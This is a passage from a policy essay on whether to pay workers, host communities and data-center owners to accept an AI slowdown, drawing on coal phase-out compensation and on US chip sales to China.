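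### Would workers and host communities have to be paid too?

The coal evidence suggests that paying workers and communities would win more votes than paying owners. In the Spanish negotiations, union representatives gave protection for workers and investment in mining towns as reasons they accepted the agreement. Bolet and colleagues also cite research finding that cash seems more like a bribe to people than community projects do.

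In a national survey of Americans by Gaikwad and colleagues, 58% of people with no household member in the fossil-fuel industry would rather pay entire communities than only the individuals who lost their jobs, compared with 37% of people with a link to the industry.

AI differs from coal in that many communities want to keep data centers out. A town that voted to restrict them doesn't need compensation for a construction freeze. Places that already have data centers could lose tax revenue if the chips were idle for long. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, relies heavily on that revenue. The government could replace some of the lost taxes for a few years, as regional funds do in coal areas.

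A construction freeze would hurt builders and electricians the most, since a finished data center needs relatively few staff. Paying 100,000 of them $50,000 each would be a cheap way to weaken opposition from construction unions. It would cost $5 billion, about 5% of the estimated $102 billion for the owners' losses. A training cap would threaten fewer of these jobs, at least at first, because existing data centers would keep running and developers could still build more for inference.

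Payments to workers wouldn't win over the owners. But if the owners' influence depends partly on being able to argue that a slowdown would destroy jobs, helping workers could reduce how much the government has to offer the owners.

### If rival countries keep going

Paying American owners would not directly slow a laboratory in China. If Chinese companies carried on, the American public would get less safety for its money, and opponents would have a better argument against the slowdown. In the earlier example, the policy was worth 300 to the public and cost the owner 100. If foreign competition reduced the public benefit to 80, the slowdown would cost more than it was worth. Congress should then reject it, even though a buyout might still get it passed.

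Governments have sometimes offered to pay other countries for phasing out coal. About 56% of the coal compensation that Nacke and colleagues counted was international. Most of this was for Indonesia, Vietnam and South Africa, although donors had committed only $25 billion of an estimated $107 billion. Nacke and colleagues estimate that compensating China and India on the same basis for ending coal power fast enough to limit warming to 2°C would cost $2.4 trillion, more than eleven times the current worldwide total.

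An international AI fund could plausibly pay a smaller country that hosts a few large data centers. Congress seems very unlikely to pay Chinese companies, especially since leaders of both parties want to stop them from getting chips. Lau and colleagues report that, as of May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both support adding chip restrictions to the year-end defense bill. Congress would struggle to justify paying American owners to idle their chips while China could still buy new ones.

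The government could instead sign contracts with American owners that take effect only if rival countries accept a similar limit. Owners would know in advance what they would get under a deal, and the government would owe nothing if the talks failed. But the payment would have to be high enough to keep owners from trying to sabotage the talks.
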